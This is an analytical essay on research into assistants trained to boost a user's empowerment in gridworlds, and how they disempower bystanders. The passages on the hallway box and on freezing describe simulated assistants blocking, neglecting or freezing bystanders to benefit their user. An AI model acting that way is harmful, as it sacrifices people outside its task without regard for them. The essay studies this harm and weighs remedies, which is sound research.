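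A bystander is someone who shares the environment but whom the assistant is not rewarded for helping. Bystander disempowerment means that this person has less effective empowerment than they would if the assistant acted at random. Yang and colleagues built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid to study it. The 2026 revision of their paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tests many more layouts and adds an assistant rewarded for helping the user reach a goal.

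### A box in the hallway

The 2025 version focuses on four hand-designed grids. In one, the user and the bystander each have to touch a key and then reach a star. Both can stand on the star at once and each gets a separate reward, so they aren't competing. The assistant can push and pull boxes but doesn't know either person's goal.

An assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment learned to push a box to the right, which blocked the hallway the bystander needed. According to Yang and colleagues, the user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards but never did, because its reward didn't include the bystander's options.

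The same thing happened in all four grids, and with three other rewards: discrete choice, entropic choice and the variance used in AvE. In a grid where the assistant could only push boxes, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. Limiting what an assistant can do therefore doesn't necessarily protect other people.

These grids show that disempowerment can happen, but not how common it is. Yang and colleagues say disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can pass through at a time. They started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible.

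### What the measure counts

The revised experiments use 5×5 grids. For each person and each possible first action, the program simulates many three-step trajectories in which the person takes that action and then moves at random, while everyone else moves at random throughout. It then calculates how much information the first action carries about the person's final position.

The shortcut counts only the first action, not the whole sequence as in the formal definition. Suppose someone on a long corridor moves left or right at random for three steps. The whole sequence carries 1.81 bits about where they end up, but the first action alone carries only 0.31 bits, because the two later moves act as noise. The shortcut can still show whether a person has gained or lost control, but its values are much lower than the formal ones.

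Yang and colleagues' random-action estimate is a lower bound on potential empowerment, although they describe it as a lower bound on effective empowerment. Someone who always walks straight to the same goal has no effective empowerment, but the random-action estimate for them can be well above zero.

The measure can also miss serious harm. From the centre of an empty 5×5 grid, a person who may move or stay put can reach 21 cells within three steps. If the assistant stands on one of these cells at the edge, the person can still reach 20, so their potential empowerment falls by only 0.07 bits, even if the blocked cell is their goal.

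Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander also depends on the baseline. An assistant that acts at random sometimes frees a trapped person by accident, so an assistant that ignores a trapped bystander can count as disempowering them by comparison, even though it has done nothing to them. Using an assistant that stands still as the baseline would separate neglect from interference.

### How often bystanders lose out

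The researchers tested 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. Two kinds have a body, so they must walk to a box to move it and can get in people's way. One of these can push and pull boxes, and the other can only push. The other two kinds have no body and can move any box on the grid. One of them can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

The researchers compared two rewards for the assistant, the user's empowerment and the likelihood that the user reaches their goal. The second reward represents goal inference, but the assistant is told the goal instead of having to infer it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

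| Assistant | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user reaching their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body and moves nearby boxes (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| No body, moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| No body, moves any box or freezes the bystander | 27% | 96% |

For the assistants with bodies, the differences between the two rewards could be due to chance (a chi-square test on the counts gives $p = 0.39$ and $0.47$). For the assistants without bodies, the differences are highly significant ($p = 0.0001$ without freezing, and far smaller with freezing).

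The 2025 paper presented disempowerment as a problem with objectives that ignore people's goals. The table suggests that the problem is broader. An assistant that knows exactly what the user wants harms bystanders at least as often as one that ignores the user's goal, and much more often if it can freeze them. Neither reward accounts for the bystander, which seems to matter more than whether the assistant knows the user's goal.

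We can't infer from the percentages how often this would happen in a real building. The layout generator looks for a starting position where boxes can trap the user, and it places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path to their goal, so the user starts with a lot to gain and the bystander with a lot to lose. The simulated people follow a path-planning program, so they can't ask the assistant to move or complain when it blocks them. The percentages also count small losses the same as large ones.

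### How the assistant gets in the way

Yang and colleagues identify four ways the bystander loses out. The simplest is that an assistant with a body stops on the bystander's goal, so the bystander can't reach it until the assistant moves.

An assistant can also create a bottleneck, as it did with the box in the hallway. If it is rewarded based on the user's empowerment, it gets the same reward whether it moves a box away from the user into an unused corner or into the bystander's only way out, as long as the user has the same options either way.

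In other layouts, the bystander is trapped and the assistant leaves them there, because freeing them would delay its help to the user without raising the user's empowerment.

The fourth way is to freeze the bystander. A freeze lasts four steps, which is longer than the three-step horizon, so a newly frozen person has 0 bits of empowerment. Freezing the bystander can help an assistant that is rewarded when the user reaches their goal. For example, if both people are heading for the same doorway, it lets the user go first.

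An assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment has much less reason to freeze a bystander because it models the bystander as moving at random. Suppose the bystander is next to a doorway the user needs. A bystander going through the doorway would always step into it, but one choosing at random among five moves would do so only one time in five. If the bystander is already in the doorway, freezing them keeps it blocked, whereas a random move would probably clear it. On average, freezing a randomly moving bystander therefore does little for the user.

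This protection is accidental, and a more accurate model of the bystander could remove it. If the assistant could predict that the bystander was about to block the user, freezing the bystander would raise its estimate of the user's empowerment. In the 2025 experiments, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander in one hand-designed grid, and did so more often as training went on.

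### What the theorem adds

The revised paper also gives conditions under which the bystander is disempowered (Theorem 4.3). One condition is that an offset, which absorbs all the differences the proof doesn't treat separately, stays within a fixed bound.

The conclusion that the bystander loses empowerment depends largely on assuming a limit to the assistant's other effects. If a blocked doorway reduces the bystander's empowerment by 1 bit, and everything else the assistant does changes it by at most 0.4 bits, the bystander must lose at least 0.6 bits. This follows almost immediately from the assumption. If the other effects could be as large as 1.5 bits, the argument would not rule out the bystander ending up better off.

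Applying the theorem to a new layout requires showing that the other effects are small there, which may be about as hard as measuring the bystander's empowerment directly. The theorem is a useful way to state when one person's gain comes with another's loss, but the evidence that this is common comes from the experiments.

### Rewarding the assistant for both people

An obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the reward:

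$$r_{\text{assistant}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{user}}(s) + \mathcal{E}_{\text{bystander}}(s).$$

Yang and colleagues call this joint empowerment and credit it to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020). But *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, the 2020 paper, defines joint empowerment differently, as the most information that everyone's combined actions can carry into the next state.

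The two definitions can give different values. Suppose a stairway lamp has a switch at each end, and flipping either switch changes the lamp but flipping both leaves it as it was. Together, two people have one bit of control over the lamp. If each assumes that the other flips at random, neither has any control alone, so the sum is zero. If each assumes that the other leaves the switch alone, each has one bit, so the sum is two.

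Van der Heiden and colleagues added their version to a task reward that all the agents shared. In one test, three agents had to spread out to three landmarks without colliding. Compared with the same kind of training without the extra reward, the collision rate fell from 53.3% to 13.3% and the success rate rose from 80.5% to 95.9%. These are good results for cooperation, but no agent was entitled to be helped first, so they don't show what happens when a user and a bystander need different things.

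Yang and colleagues tested the sum in 106 layouts. They report that the bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the other 48%. On average, the bystander received more reward and the user received less than they did with an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment (both $p < 0.001$).

The gains in empowerment were small. In the layouts where the bystander's empowerment increased, it was 2.08% above the level with a random assistant, and in the others it was 0.59% below. The 2025 appendix also lists 51 layouts with an increase and 55 without, which would make the share with an increase 48%, not 52%.

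The 106 layouts come from the older experiment, not from the 400 in the main table. For that experiment, the researchers made 110 versions of the hand-designed hallway grid by moving only the key and the goal. The bystander was disempowered in 106 of them (96%), and the researchers tested the remedy only on those. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway.

The assistant's reward doesn't depend on where the goals are, so moving them barely changes its incentives, and the 110 versions nearly repeat one experiment. This explains most of the difference from the 43% and 56% in the main table. The researchers also used a different criterion here, counting a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment fell during training while the user's rose. Because the versions are so similar, the p-values are weaker evidence than they seem, and the sum still needs testing on layouts with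 different walls and starting positions.

The user's lower reward is a more serious concern, since the assistant's purpose is to help the user. In the original hallway grid, both people still did better with an assistant using the joint reward than with one acting randomly. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that accepts a lower reward for the user to protect a bystander may be better aligned with wider social values, but they leave open whether assistants should do this.

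Protecting bystanders doesn't always slow an agent down much. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot learned to cross a crowd of five simulated people. The robot was rewarded for reaching its own destination and for the empowerment of the people around it. Those people took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their destinations, compared with 10.7 seconds when the robot used a leading navigation method, while the robot's own time rose only from 10.6 to 10.9 seconds. People also took 9.1 seconds when they couldn't see the robot and so never had to avoid it.

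The robot managed this partly by waiting for people to pass. In a study with 30 participants, it also received the highest ratings for social behaviour. A short wait is enough when people are only passing through, but not when a box permanently blocks the only exit.

### How much each person should count

The sum gives the bystander the same weight as the user, but a much smaller weight may prevent a lot of the harm. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) varied the weight one agent gave to another's reward. The two agents shared a workshop with a single key, and each needed the key to make a box. An agent lost a point for every step it took, and 100 points if it couldn't finish.

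| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's points any weight above 1/90. If that weight is above 1, the first agent will also give up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which doesn't improve the total.

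The box in the hallway resembles the first case. If the user has the same options wherever the box goes, any positive weight on the bystander's empowerment would lead the agent to put it somewhere harmless. Yang and colleagues tested only equal weights, so their results don't show how much of the user's loss was necessary. A very small weight might not work in practice, because errors in estimating the user's empowerment could be larger than its effect.

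When the two people's interests conflict, how they are combined also matters. Suppose the bystander currently has four options and the assistant can choose among three plans. The table compares the sum with the inequality-averse formula from Heitzig and Potham, applied here to empowerment with $\xi = 1$. Lower values are better for that formula.

| Plan | User's options | Bystander's options | Sum in bits | Inequality-averse total |
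|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the bystander | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1.125 |
| Keep the hallway clear | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Mainly help the bystander | 2 | 11 | 4.46 | 0.591 |

An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment chooses the first plan. One rewarded for the sum chooses the third, which leaves the user with the fewest options. The inequality-averse assistant keeps the hallway clear. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying numbers of options, so rewarding the sum already discourages leaving anyone with almost no options, but the sum can still increase when one person loses many options if another gains enough.

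That assistant won't always favour the user, though. Heitzig and Potham require anonymity, so the total can't change if two people swap amounts of power. If the user has 3 bits and the bystander has none, an extra bit improves the total eight times as much if it goes to the bystander. A robot bought to help a nurse could therefore spend its day with whichever patient had the fewest options, which may be fair but isn't what most people would expect of a nurse's assistant.

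Another approach is to penalise the assistant for making a bystander worse off without rewarding it for making them better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do this by giving no credit for improvements beyond the starting point. In the three plans, this caps the bystander at four options, or 2 bits. The totals are then 3, 4 and 3 bits, so the assistant keeps the hallway clear. This seems closer to what we expect of someone who works for one person in a shared building. But the assistant would have no reason to free a bystander who was already trapped when it arrived.

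Giving people different weights can hinder new bystanders. In another test from *Be Considerate*, walking through one agent's garden upset that agent. When the acting agent gave the garden's owner a weight of 10, it spent 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. The researchers note that suitable weights may be hard to choose, partly because agents' rewards can be on very different scales. Measuring everyone's empowerment in bits provides a common unit, but one more bit may matter far more to one person than to another.

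The assistant also has to know who is affected. Yang and colleagues point out that joint empowerment requires it to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic as the number of people grows. For language-model assistants, the bystander may not be present. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants designed for one user, defines a "non-user" as anyone who doesn't operate the assistant but is affected by its stored information, sensors or actions. A person mentioned in someone else's email, for example, has no position on a grid, and an assistant that doesn't represent them can't calculate what they could lose.
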